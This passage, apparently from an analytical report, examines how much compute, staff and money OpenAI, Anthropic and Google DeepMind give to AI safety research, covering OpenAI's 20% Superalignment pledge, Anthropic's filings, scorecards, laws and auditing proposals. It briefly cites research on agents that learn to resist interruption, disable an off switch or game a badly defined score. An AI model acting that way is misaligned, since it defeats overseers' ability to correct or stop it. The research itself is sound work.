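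By all these accounts, OpenAI gave the team much less than a fifth of its compute. The reason is less clear. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. Sutskever had voted to fire him and never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to win an argument over compute. Another source disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the start.

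Whether commercialization is to blame for the compute shortage depends partly on when the shortage began. If it mostly began after November, Sutskever's loss of influence is a confounder, because a laboratory with nothing to sell might also deny compute to a team whose leader had tried to remove the chief executive. If it began in July, the boardroom fight can't explain how it started, and competition for chips with products and new models is a likelier cause. Both explanations may hold, since the shortage could have begun in July and worsened in November.

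### What counted toward the 20%

In July 2024, a group of senators asked OpenAI how it would dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research, as it had pledged, or, if it wouldn't, what percentage it was dedicating (Senator Schatz's office, *Letter to OpenAI*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, 2024). His letter added that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to cover safety work throughout the company, not just one team. Altman repeated this on social media, writing of giving at least 20% to safety efforts "across the entire company" (post reproduced in NDTV, *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*).

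The 2023 announcement supports part of this. In the opening summary, OpenAI introduces the new team and promises 20% of compute to "this effort" in the same sentence, so most readers would think the compute was for the team. Further down, though, OpenAI assigns the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", calls the team its chief bet on basic research, and expects "many teams to contribute". OpenAI can fairly say that it never reserved all the compute for one team.

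OpenAI has much less basis for counting every kind of safety work toward the pledge. In the announcement, it described the new team's research as "in addition to" its existing work on making ChatGPT safer and on risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation. A filter that stops ChatGPT from insulting people is part of the company's safety efforts but has nothing to do with controlling an AI system smarter than its makers. If such filters count, OpenAI could meet the pledge with compute it would have used on its products anyway. Altman's version of the 2023 pledge is loose enough to cover safety research in the broad sense, although the original covered only one subject within the narrow sense.

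Later accounts of the promise also changed how much compute it covered. OpenAI's original wording covered only compute it had "secured to date", and Kwon's letter kept that limit. In 2023, the South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips due to arrive later. The senators and Altman left out the word "secured", so the promise seemed to cover a fifth of all OpenAI's compute.

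### How much compute is 20%?

Even the original wording doesn't specify an amount or a timetable. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

If OpenAI's compute triples every year, starting from C in the year beginning July 2023, it has C, 3C, 9C and 27C over four years, or 40C in total. The table gives the pledge as a share of each year's compute.

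| What the pledge might mean | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05C a year: a fifth of one year's compute, spread over four years | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2C (0.5%) |
| 0.2C a year: a fifth of the 2023 capacity, for four years | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.8C (2%) |
| A fifth of all the compute OpenAI has each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 8C (20%) |

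The largest version of the pledge is 40 times the smallest. Even if the company keeps its pledge, a fixed amount shrinks as a share of its compute as the company grows. A team with 0.2C every year would start with a fifth of OpenAI's compute and end with less than a hundredth. The bottom row is the natural meaning of Altman's post, but it fits the 2023 wording only if OpenAI had already secured the chips for its later growth.

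Annual tripling is close to the best available measurement. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. Newer chips usually do more work per dollar, so OpenAI's computing power has probably grown faster than its spending, and a fixed pledge has probably shrunk faster as a share of the total. If compute quadrupled every year, 0.2C would be 0.3% of the fourth year's total and 0.05C would be less than 0.1%.

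A small share of a lab's compute can still be a large amount. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. On that estimate, 1% of OpenAI's compute was about 0.1% to 0.15% of the world's total. In the example above, 1% of the fourth year's compute is 0.27C, more than the 0.2C a year that a fifth of the 2023 capacity would provide.

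The flexible timetable makes it hard to prove that OpenAI broke its pledge. Suppose OpenAI meant 0.2C in total, and the 1% to 2% in the New Yorker's report was a share of C. If safety teams received 0.02C in each of the first three years, OpenAI would still owe 0.14C, or about 0.5% of its compute in the fourth year. That year ends in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the smallest version of the pledge. But the compute would arrive three years after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, too late for the team to use it. The testimony is good evidence that OpenAI failed to support the team it had announced, and weaker evidence that it broke the literal pledge.

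### Anthropic's sample week

The most detailed disclosure so far comes from Anthropic, which included compute allocation in its measurements of AI development in September 2026. In a sample week, 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. For AI-driven R&D, the safety share was about 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of the safety work.

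Several news reports misreported these numbers. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring", and Scripps News gave much the same account. Both use the wrong denominator, because the percentages exclude the compute used to serve customers. They also suggest that the numerator is routine monitoring of AI agents, when it includes research on alignment and interpretability.

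EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes the 12% as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven research of any kind. This is probably a mistake, since *אנתרופיק מציגה*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, and *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni's Reuters report, both state that 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D went to safety.

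The phrase "6% to 12%" also makes two separate measurements look like the ends of a range. The 6% is safety's share of all Anthropic's R&D compute, and the 12% is its share of the compute for AI-driven research, which is only one part of that R&D. If AI-driven research used a quarter of the R&D compute, for example, safety could take 12% of that quarter and 4% of the rest, which comes to 6% overall. The 12% suggests that Anthropic's safety researchers have AI do an unusually large part of their work.

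Anthropic calls the estimates conservative. Soni reports that the company counted compute as capability work when the work advanced safety and capability equally, a rule that would exclude some research on human feedback from the safety count. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company cautioned that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. For example, a researcher who spends a month reading transcripts for signs of deception uses very little compute. But Anthropic chose the week and classified its own work, and one week can't show a trend.

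Anthropic's financial disclosures make it possible to estimate safety's share of all its compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at least $5.93 billion (66%) of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Applying safety's 6% share of R&D compute to that 66% gives about 4% of all compute. The estimate is rough, because the 6% comes from one week in July while the spending covers the previous six months, and some internal use isn't R&D.

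The same numbers are good evidence that safety compute rose in absolute terms. Six percent of $5.93 billion is about $356 million for half a year, or roughly $710 million a year. Anthropic's entire compute bill for 2023 was $433 million, according to You. Even if all of it had gone to safety research, Anthropic would have been spending more on safety compute in 2026. This holds as long as safety's usual share of R&D compute in 2026 was above about 3.7%. Nobody outside the company knows the 2023 share, so the share could have risen or fallen since.

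Commercial growth paid for this compute but also increased the revenue a lab gives up by using it for safety research. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. A manager who gives chips to safety research in 2026 is therefore probably turning away more revenue than in 2025, though these figures are averages, and moving one more chip from safety research to customers might earn more or less.

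### OpenAI's shift in 2026

OpenAI has given outsiders less information. Mark Chen, one of its research leaders, told MIT Technology Review in 2026 that the company had moved 5% to 10% of its compute toward safety. This figure describes a change, so it doesn't show safety's total share. The total would be 8% to 13% if safety already had 3% of the compute, or close to 5% to 10% if it had almost none.

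The meaning of "safety" matters here as well, because monitoring now takes a lot of compute. In August 2026, OpenAI said a new system for monitoring its riskiest work added about 20% to the compute used by the work it covered (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is unrelated to the 20% in the 2023 pledge. If the monitored work used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would add only 2% to the company's total, and that 2% would go to running the monitor rather than to research.

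| Figure | What it counts | Share of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge: 20% | Superintelligence alignment | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years, to July 2027 |
| The team's reported compute: 1% to 2% | One team's work | OpenAI's compute, date unclear | July 2023 to May 2024 |
| Anthropic: 6% | Safety work | R&D compute | One week in July 2026 |
| Anthropic: 12% | Safety work | AI-driven R&D compute | The same week |
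| OpenAI's shift: 5% to 10% | Compute moved toward safety | OpenAI's compute | 2026 |
| OpenAI's monitoring: 20% | Monitoring | The work it monitors | From August 2026 |

Whether Chen's 5% to 10% would meet the pledge depends on whether OpenAI promised safety a fifth of its 2023 capacity or a fifth of each year's compute. In the tripling example, 5% of the fourth year's compute is 1.35C, which is more than a fifth of the 2023 capacity would supply over all four years. If OpenAI instead owed a fifth of each year's compute, as Altman's post implies, 5% to 10% would be only a quarter to a half of what it promised. Neither comparison accounts for how much of the work concerned superintelligence.

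Anthropic's 6% isn't a good measure of the pledge either, because Anthropic never made a similar one and its figure is a share of current research compute. The figures also don't establish which company devotes a larger share of its compute to safety. If OpenAI's 5% is a share of compute that includes serving customers, it is larger than Anthropic's share on the same basis, which is only about 4%.

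### A pledge that outsiders could check

OpenAI could have avoided most of this argument by specifying five things in 2023.

| What to specify | OpenAI's 2023 pledge | A version outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Compute "dedicated" to the work | Chip-hours actually used, adjusted for how powerful each chip is |
| Denominator | Compute "secured to date", with no amount | A stated amount of compute, or a share of each year's total |
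| Period | Four years | Four years, with a minimum for every quarter |
| Eligible work | Superintelligence alignment | A written definition, with a rule for research that also improves products |
| Auditor | None | An outside organisation that can inspect the company's usage records |

A quarterly minimum would stop a company from leaving most of the compute until the end. Counting hours used rather than hours budgeted would stop it from claiming credit for chips that sat idle or that a team couldn't access.

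*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to keep the necessary records. Dean and Larsen designed their system to verify that companies were slowing capability research, but much of it would also work for a safety pledge. A company would log every job its chips ran, with the owner, the type of chip and the hours used. It would convert the hours to a common unit, such as the output of one Nvidia H100 chip, so that an hour on an older chip counted for less than an hour on a newer one. People and AI systems would sort the jobs by purpose. The company might publish the results every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects, and an outside auditor would check them.

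Their example of such a disclosure uses invented figures to show why a pledge needs a clear denominator. Capability R&D takes 64% of the company's compute, other R&D takes 4%, and running misuse classifiers takes another 4%. If all the other R&D were safety research, the company could truthfully report that safety received 4% of its total compute, 6% of its R&D compute, or, if it included the classifiers, 8% of its total compute.

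The definition of eligible work matters just as much. Dean and Larsen would class a job as capability work if it advanced capabilities at all, even if it also improved safety. Anthropic's rule is more lenient, though it still excludes jobs that advance both equally from the safety total. Applying Dean and Larsen's rule to Anthropic's sample week would probably give a figure below 6%.

Dean and Larsen warn that a company could cheat by mislabelling capability work or running it on someone else's chips. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, an audit could confirm that a company had cut capability research from two-thirds of its compute to a fifth, but could entirely miss a safety share the size of Anthropic's. A safety pledge should be easier to check in one respect, because the company only has to prove that the jobs it claims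 as safety research were genuine. An auditor could examine those jobs closely and would need only a reliable total for the rest.

An auditor's findings are more credible if the company can be penalized for misleading the auditor. Dean and Larsen recommend publishing the figures in the safety framework that companies release under California's SB 53, then moving them as soon as possible to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. OpenAI made its 20% pledge in a blog post that was also a recruitment notice.

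## Spending, official filings and legal disclosure

Companies are legally liable for what they put in financial filings, but no known filing gives a safety budget for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The filings do give total costs and staff numbers, which show how fast safety research would have had to grow to keep the same share of each.

### Anthropic's accounts

Reporters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September 2026, a month before the public version. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic didn't disclose its spending on safety research. According to the article, Anthropic told investors that the returns on this spending were unclear and that safety research competed with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* adds that Anthropic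 called the work "resource-intensive". Anthropic thus acknowledges the trade-off critics describe, but outsiders can't tell how it divides its money between safety research and model development.

Press accounts of the 26 October public filing and an amendment a week later contain many new numbers but no safety budget. Reporters could have missed one in such a long document.

| Item | What Anthropic reported |
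|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | $3.2 billion, up from $120 million |
| Employees | About 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026 |
| Matching of charitable donations | A $2.0 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Work with governments on AI's economic and social effects | A $200 million commitment |
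| Safety research | No amount in the press accounts |
| Safety staff | No number in the press accounts |

The two cost lines come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), and the staff numbers come from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Hindustan Times reported the $200 million commitment on the day of the filing. The commitment could count as safety research only in the broad sense.

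American accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development costs, but have no category for safety. The rules can force a company to publish numbers it hasn't volunteered. According to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank in its first confidential filing, five confidential amendments and the October version. It also left out its third-quarter results. It supplied both on 2 November, eleven days before its June accounts would generally have become too old to use, but no similar deadline applied to a safety budget.

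Adding Anthropic's revenue to the operating losses reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) gives total operating costs of about $3.3 billion for the first half of 2025 and $17.0 billion for the first half of 2026. Safety spending therefore had to grow 5.1-fold in a year to keep its share of total costs, while safety compute had to grow only 3.8-fold to keep its share of compute spending.

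Much of the difference comes from selling through other companies. Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnership costs grew about 27-fold, mostly because it paid $2.7 billion more in fees to partners such as the cloud companies that resell Claude. Its other costs grew 4.3-fold. Like hiring salespeople, paying partner fees lowers safety's share without reducing safety research.

Spending can also change because prices change, even if the amount of research stays the same. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which the company said cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. A safety team that ran the same experiments on chips at twice the price would double its compute spending without doing more research.

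The annual figures are no more precise. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) puts Anthropic's operating expenses for 2025 at $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute. The remaining $5.32 billion covers everything else, including an unspecified amount for safety researchers' pay.

The staff numbers are more useful. Anthropic's workforce grew 5.6-fold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If Stephen McAleese's estimate of 40 technical safety researchers was right for the end of 2024, those researchers were about 4% of staff, and Anthropic would have needed about 225 in September 2026 to keep that share.

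Anthropic's filings contain more about danger than about safety work because companies must warn investors of serious business risks. According to Rijo, Anthropic added in the November amendment that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress. This is important safety information that investors can hold the company to, but it describes what the models can do and doesn't show how many people are studying them.

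The prospectus is also a sales document, which could affect how Anthropic describes its priorities. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal business. If he is right, the prospectus may omit a safety budget partly to suit investors, and the omission would be weak evidence that the budget is small.

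### OpenAI's tax returns and Alphabet's accounts

OpenAI's nonprofit parent files a public tax return, Form 990, every year. The form covers total spending, the pay of senior staff and the organisation's largest programmes, but has no line for safety research. In its return for 2017, OpenAI reported spending $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses. That figure doesn't show how much computing its safety researchers used.

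The returns became less informative after 2019, when most of OpenAI's employees and research moved to the capped-profit arm, which doesn't publish its accounts. Comparing the nonprofit's spending before and after that year would mainly show the effect of the move.

Reports that OpenAI removed safety from its main activities concern one line on the first page of its tax return, which asks for the organisation's "mission or most significant activities". OpenAI used to answer that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". In its return for 2024, it answered that its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and did not mention safety.

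The change is evidence of how OpenAI chose to describe itself while preparing to restructure, but it is poor evidence of a cut in research because the old answer was never tied to a safety budget. The new wording also closely follows the mission in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which predates its first outside investors, so commercialization can't have produced the phrase.

Alphabet's accounts would not show even a large increase in Google DeepMind's safety budget. The company reported $49.3 billion of research and development costs for 2024, a total that covers work on products as different as search and self-driving cars. Since 2023, it has reported Google DeepMind's costs together with other shared corporate costs.

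DeepMind's main British company also files accounts, which list staff and related costs of £398 million for 2018 but don't divide the staff by subject. The accounts are a poor guide to the laboratory after 2023, since many of the Google Brain researchers who joined it worked for Google in the United States.

### Money for outside researchers

The laboratories have been readier to publish what they give to other people's safety research.

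| Commitment | Amount | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, October 2023 | More than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists | Independent researchers |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, December 2023 | $10 million, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive | Universities, nonprofits and individuals |
| OpenAI Foundation, October 2025 | $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", with no timetable | Mostly yet to be chosen |
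| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, February 2026 | $7.5 million | Researchers funded through a programme led by the UK's AI Security Institute |

OpenAI offered Superalignment grants of $100,000 to $2 million and $150,000 fellowships for graduate students, half for living costs and half for computing and other research expenses. These sums can make a large difference to a university group's work but are small compared with a frontier lab's budget. The program's full $10 million is less than 2% of the roughly $710 million a year that Anthropic's 2026 figures imply for safety compute.

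The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit parent is now called, made a far larger pledge, but it is unclear how much will fund safety research. Most of the money could go to health. Spending on AI resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with AI's risks, could cover defences against cyberattacks or engineered diseases as well as research on AI models.

Anthropic's fellowship programme is closer to internal research. When it began in late 2024, Anthropic planned to support 10 to 15 people for six months, giving each $2,100 a week and about $10,000 a month for research costs. That comes to roughly $115,000 per fellow, or at most $1.7 million for the group. Anthropic's researchers also supervise the fellows, which takes staff time that these figures don't include.

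Anthropic has set aside much more in shares. Mint reports that it issued about 847 million shares to a wholly owned public benefit subsidiary. They were worth about $70 billion at the $83 offer price reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mint also reports that the founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares. None of this counts as safety spending until someone sells the shares and spends the money on safety research. The $2.0 billion charge for matching donations is nearly three times the estimate for yearly safety compute, but the donations may go to charities of any kind.

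A laboratory's grant to outside researchers increases the world's safety research, but not necessarily the laboratory's own. The recipients choose many of their own questions and can usually publish without the company's approval, so their work may be more useful to other researchers. But they seldom have access to unreleased models or training records, and a grant to study a released model can't replace an internal team that studies the next one. A grant may also pay for work that another donor would have funded anyway.

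Adding grants to the other measures can count the same work several times. An Anthropic fellow might appear in Glass.ai's staff estimate, a list of Anthropic papers, the company's safety compute and the cost of the fellowship programme. A professor with an OpenAI grant might appear only in OpenAI's total giving.

### What the scorecards grade

Outside organisations also grade the laboratories, but a rising grade does not necessarily mean more safety research. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts reviews evidence on each company and gives it a letter grade in several areas, such as risk assessment, current harms, governance and plans for controlling highly capable AI. The institute averages these into an overall grade. A list of the company's safety research is only one of the dozens of indicators the panel sees.

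| Company | December 2024 grade | December 2025 grade | Safety papers in 2024 | Safety papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | 11 | 20 |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ | 12 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | 11 | 9 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind improved their grades while publishing fewer safety papers. This is possible because a company can earn a better grade by publishing a whistleblowing policy or answering the institute's questionnaire. The institute also changed its indicators between the two editions, which may explain part of the improvement. Even with fixed indicators, a C+ is a judgement about quality and can't be converted into a number of researchers or dollars.

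Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on openness, giving one point for each of 100 items they adequately disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but both the items and the group of companies had changed.

One item in the 2025 edition covers how a company divides its compute among the teams working on a model. A full answer would include the safety team's share, which is the missing number. But a company earns the point for disclosing the split, whatever the amounts, so one that gave safety 1% of its compute would score the same as one that gave it 20%.

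### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, both focus on how companies manage severe risks.

| Rule | Main disclosures | Safety staff, compute or spending |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A public safety framework, reports on new models, and serious incidents reported to the state | Not required |
| RAISE Act | A public safety framework, and serious incidents reported to the state | Not required |
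| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A safety framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | Companies must provide adequate resources but need not publish amounts |

Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it tests for catastrophic risks and how far it uses outside evaluators. It could comply fully whether it had five safety researchers or five hundred. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This ban would give developers some reason to report accurately the compute figures that Dean and Larsen propose publishing in the safety framework, though the fine is small for companies of this size.

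The EU code, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed, comes closest to a rule on resources. Signatories promise to give the people responsible for managing the most serious risks suitable staff, money, information and computing power. The AI Office can ask companies for information, so European officials might eventually see figures that the public can't. Those figures would cover risk management, which includes routine testing and security, so anyone using them to measure research would first have to separate it out.

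Reports to stockholders are another possible source of data. OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, and state law requires each to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated benefit. The directors choose the standards for measuring progress, so they could include the number of safety researchers in every report or leave it out.

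### What embedded evaluators could check

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much of an employee's access. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will host evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow its AI development only if the rest of the industry does too.

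Embedded evaluators could compare a company's claims with records that outsiders never see. Payroll data and team lists would show how many people have safety jobs, and interviews would show how much of their time goes to research. Records of chip use would show whether a team received the compute in its budget.

Evaluators could check a company's reported safety compute without inspecting every job. Suppose the company reports that safety uses 6% of its R&D compute, and evaluators examine a random sample of 100 jobs it labelled as safety, with larger jobs more likely to be chosen. If 85 are genuine, the corrected share is 85% of 6%, or 5.1%. The 85% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so the corrected share could be roughly 4.7% to 5.5%. The evaluators would also need to sample jobs not labelled as safety, in case the company had overlooked safety research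 done by other teams.

If the evaluators could see only current work, they would produce another snapshot, like Anthropic's week in July. To measure growth, they would also need payroll and computing records from earlier years, if the company had kept them, and permission to publish the totals. They could then apply one definition of safety research to both 2022 and 2026.

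## Choosing a baseline: nonprofit OpenAI and DeepMind before 2022

Complete records from 2022 and 2026 would show how much a laboratory's safety research had changed, but not how much of the change commercialization caused. The causal effect is a difference between two amounts in the same year:

effect of commercialization = safety research with commercialization − safety research without it

Researchers can try to measure how much safety research a laboratory did after it began selling products, but they can only estimate how much it would have done otherwise. That estimate is the counterfactual baseline, and the answer depends heavily on which baseline they choose. For example, if a laboratory published 10 safety papers a year before it sold anything and publishes 40 a year now, commercialization added 30 papers a year only if the laboratory would still be publishing 10 without it.

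| What would have happened without products | Papers a year without products | Effect of commercialization |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory carries on as before | 10 | +30 |
| It keeps growing at its earlier pace | 35 | +5 |
| Its donors lose interest and it shrinks | 4 | +36 |
| New donors pour money into safety | 50 | −10 |

The laboratory's output quadrupled in every row, yet in the last row commercialization reduced it.

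A simple before-and-after comparison assumes the top row, which is correct only if nothing else that affects safety research changed. But between 2018 and 2026, AI models became able to write and program, governments began to regulate them, and many more people took up safety research. The early years of OpenAI and DeepMind are still the closest thing to a record of these labs without products.

### Nonprofit OpenAI, 2015 to early 2019

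OpenAI told the IRS in 2016 that it would pursue its goal "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its assets then included a $10 million loan from Altman, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. The tax returns in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show how its budget grew.

| Year | Donations | Spending | Pay as a share of spending |
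|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | 59% |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | 51% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | 26% |

Spending nearly doubled in 2018 while total pay fell slightly, so all the growth went to other expenses, probably in large part computing. A rising budget in these years is therefore poor evidence that the safety team was growing.

OpenAI's *2017 Form 990* reports all $28.5 million of that year's programme spending as a single item, with no figure for safety. OpenAI (2019) said in March of that year that around 100 people worked on capabilities, safety and policy, but it didn't say how many worked in each area.

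The missing count of safety researchers in 2019 could determine whether OpenAI's safety staff grew or shrank. Kokotajlo estimated that the company had about 30 people working on AGI safety before the departures of 2024 and about 16 afterwards. OpenAI would still have had more safety staff in late 2024 than as a nonprofit if 10 of its 100 people worked on safety in 2019, but fewer if 25 did.

The papers are easier to trace. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that played a boat-racing game and, because the score was badly defined, learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, published the paper on human preferences.

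In 2018 OpenAI researchers published *AI safety via debate*, which proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, which they published the same year, described breaking a hard task into pieces that people can handle. Both papers are safety research in the narrow sense, and OpenAI staff wrote them without a partner laboratory. The Future of Life Institute lists only two OpenAI safety papers for 2023, when the company was far larger and selling ChatGPT. Comparing the 2018 papers with that count shows no growth in five years, while comparing them with the 2024 count of 12 shows sixfold growth.

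In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it was creating a profit-making arm because it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, talented people and AI supercomputers. Its *2019 Form 990* also refers to scaling up investment in "compute and talent". OpenAI promised in the announcement that daily work would not change and that it would focus on developing technology, "not commercial products". *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020) notes that the safety team moved into the new company with almost everyone else. A researcher should therefore not expect a sudden change in safety research in March 2019, even if commercialization affected it later.

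OpenAI's leaders also considered a for-profit before they created one. According to a timeline in OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), they realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars, and by that summer they had agreed with Elon Musk, a co-founder and donor, that a for-profit was the next step. OpenAI published the timeline while Musk was suing it, so it had a reason to stress his agreement. If the dates are right, OpenAI's leaders spent about half of the nonprofit years planning to take investors' money, which leaves only about a year and a half when OpenAI neither had investors nor expected them.

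### DeepMind under Google, 2014 to 2021

Google bought DeepMind for $400 million in 2014. Tim Smith wrote for Sifted, a European technology news site, that until the chatbot boom, Google gave the lab money, hardware and the freedom to do long-term research on subjects including safety.

DeepMind's safety researchers worked mostly on systems that learn by trial and error. In 2016 one of them and a colleague at Oxford published a method for training such a system so that it doesn't learn to resist interruption. The following year the team released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of tiny games that each test for one kind of unsafe behaviour, such as disabling an off switch to keep earning points.

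*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out the team's main research agenda. It proposed extending the human-preferences method to tasks too hard for users to judge alone, by training other AI systems in the same way to help them. Leike later took a similar idea to OpenAI's Superalignment team.

Researchers elsewhere also adopted the team's vocabulary. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) sorted technical safety papers from the whole field into three categories that DeepMind's safety researchers had proposed: specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (withstanding disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling a system in operation). By 2021 DeepMind had also turned to language models, and that December its researchers published a long survey of the models' ethical and social risks, which is safety research mainly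 in the broad sense.

Google funded this work while DeepMind lost money for years. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind reported its first profit for 2020, but its revenue came from other Alphabet companies, so the profit depended on what Alphabet chose to pay it.

DeepMind's leaders tried for years to gain more independence from Google. In 2021 Parmy Olson, who later published the Glass.ai staff estimate, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the founders had wanted a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks about this change, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, an account of her report. DeepMind had real freedom before 2022, but that freedom depended on Google's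 consent.

### Small numbers

With so few papers, chance can look like a trend. If a laboratory averages three safety papers a year and the timing is random, it will publish between one and five in about 87% of years. A critic could start from a year with five papers to suggest a decline, and a company could start from a year with one to suggest growth, both using accurate counts.

The best remedy is to combine years. With an average of three papers a year, random variation is typically about 58% of a one-year count but only 33% of a three-year total. Combining OpenAI's and DeepMind's counts would reduce it further and avoid arguments over which of them deserves credit for the 2017 paper. Reporting the change as a number of papers would also help, because "six more papers a year" is easier to interpret than "growth of 300%" when the starting point is two.

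Combining years can reduce noise, but it can't supply the share of safety staff at nonprofit OpenAI, which is missing. Only OpenAI's own records or a careful reconstruction from old staff lists could provide it.

### No capable language models to study

OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018, was too limited for researchers to test whether it would help someone build a weapon. Some of the later growth in safety papers would have happened at any laboratory that had a capable model, whether or not it had customers.

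One reply is to compare only the subjects that researchers could study in both periods. Researchers had published on human feedback, interpretability and robustness before capable language models existed, and these subjects account for 60 of the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues collected for 2022 to mid-2024. The human-preferences method later worked on GPT-3, so the early research belongs to the same field as the later work.

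But controlling for better models may also remove part of commercialization's effect. Suppose safety research rises by 20 papers a year, 12 of them on abilities that older models didn't have. If university scientists would have built equally capable models anyway, those 12 papers aren't an effect of commercialization. If only commercial money could have paid for the models, the 12 papers are part of the effect, and a comparison limited to older subjects will miss them. We can't determine which is true from the 2018 record, so a careful study would report the result with and without those papers.

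### Commercial money before commercial products

As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no products, but it relied heavily on companies that did. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) lists $137 million in cash donations, along with computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft and Google. Taken at face value, the credits and discounts made up at least about 43% of the total. DeepMind relied on one company, Google, for nearly everything. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis understood when he sold the laboratory that he needed a rich parent company, according to a biography described in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026).

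Both laboratories took money from companies, so neither shows what safety research looks like without commerce. But taking a company's money is different from having to win customers. A cloud provider that donates computing credits doesn't usually set deadlines for releasing products. DeepMind before 2022 is therefore a reasonable baseline for measuring the effect of selling AI models, but not the effect of having a commercial owner.

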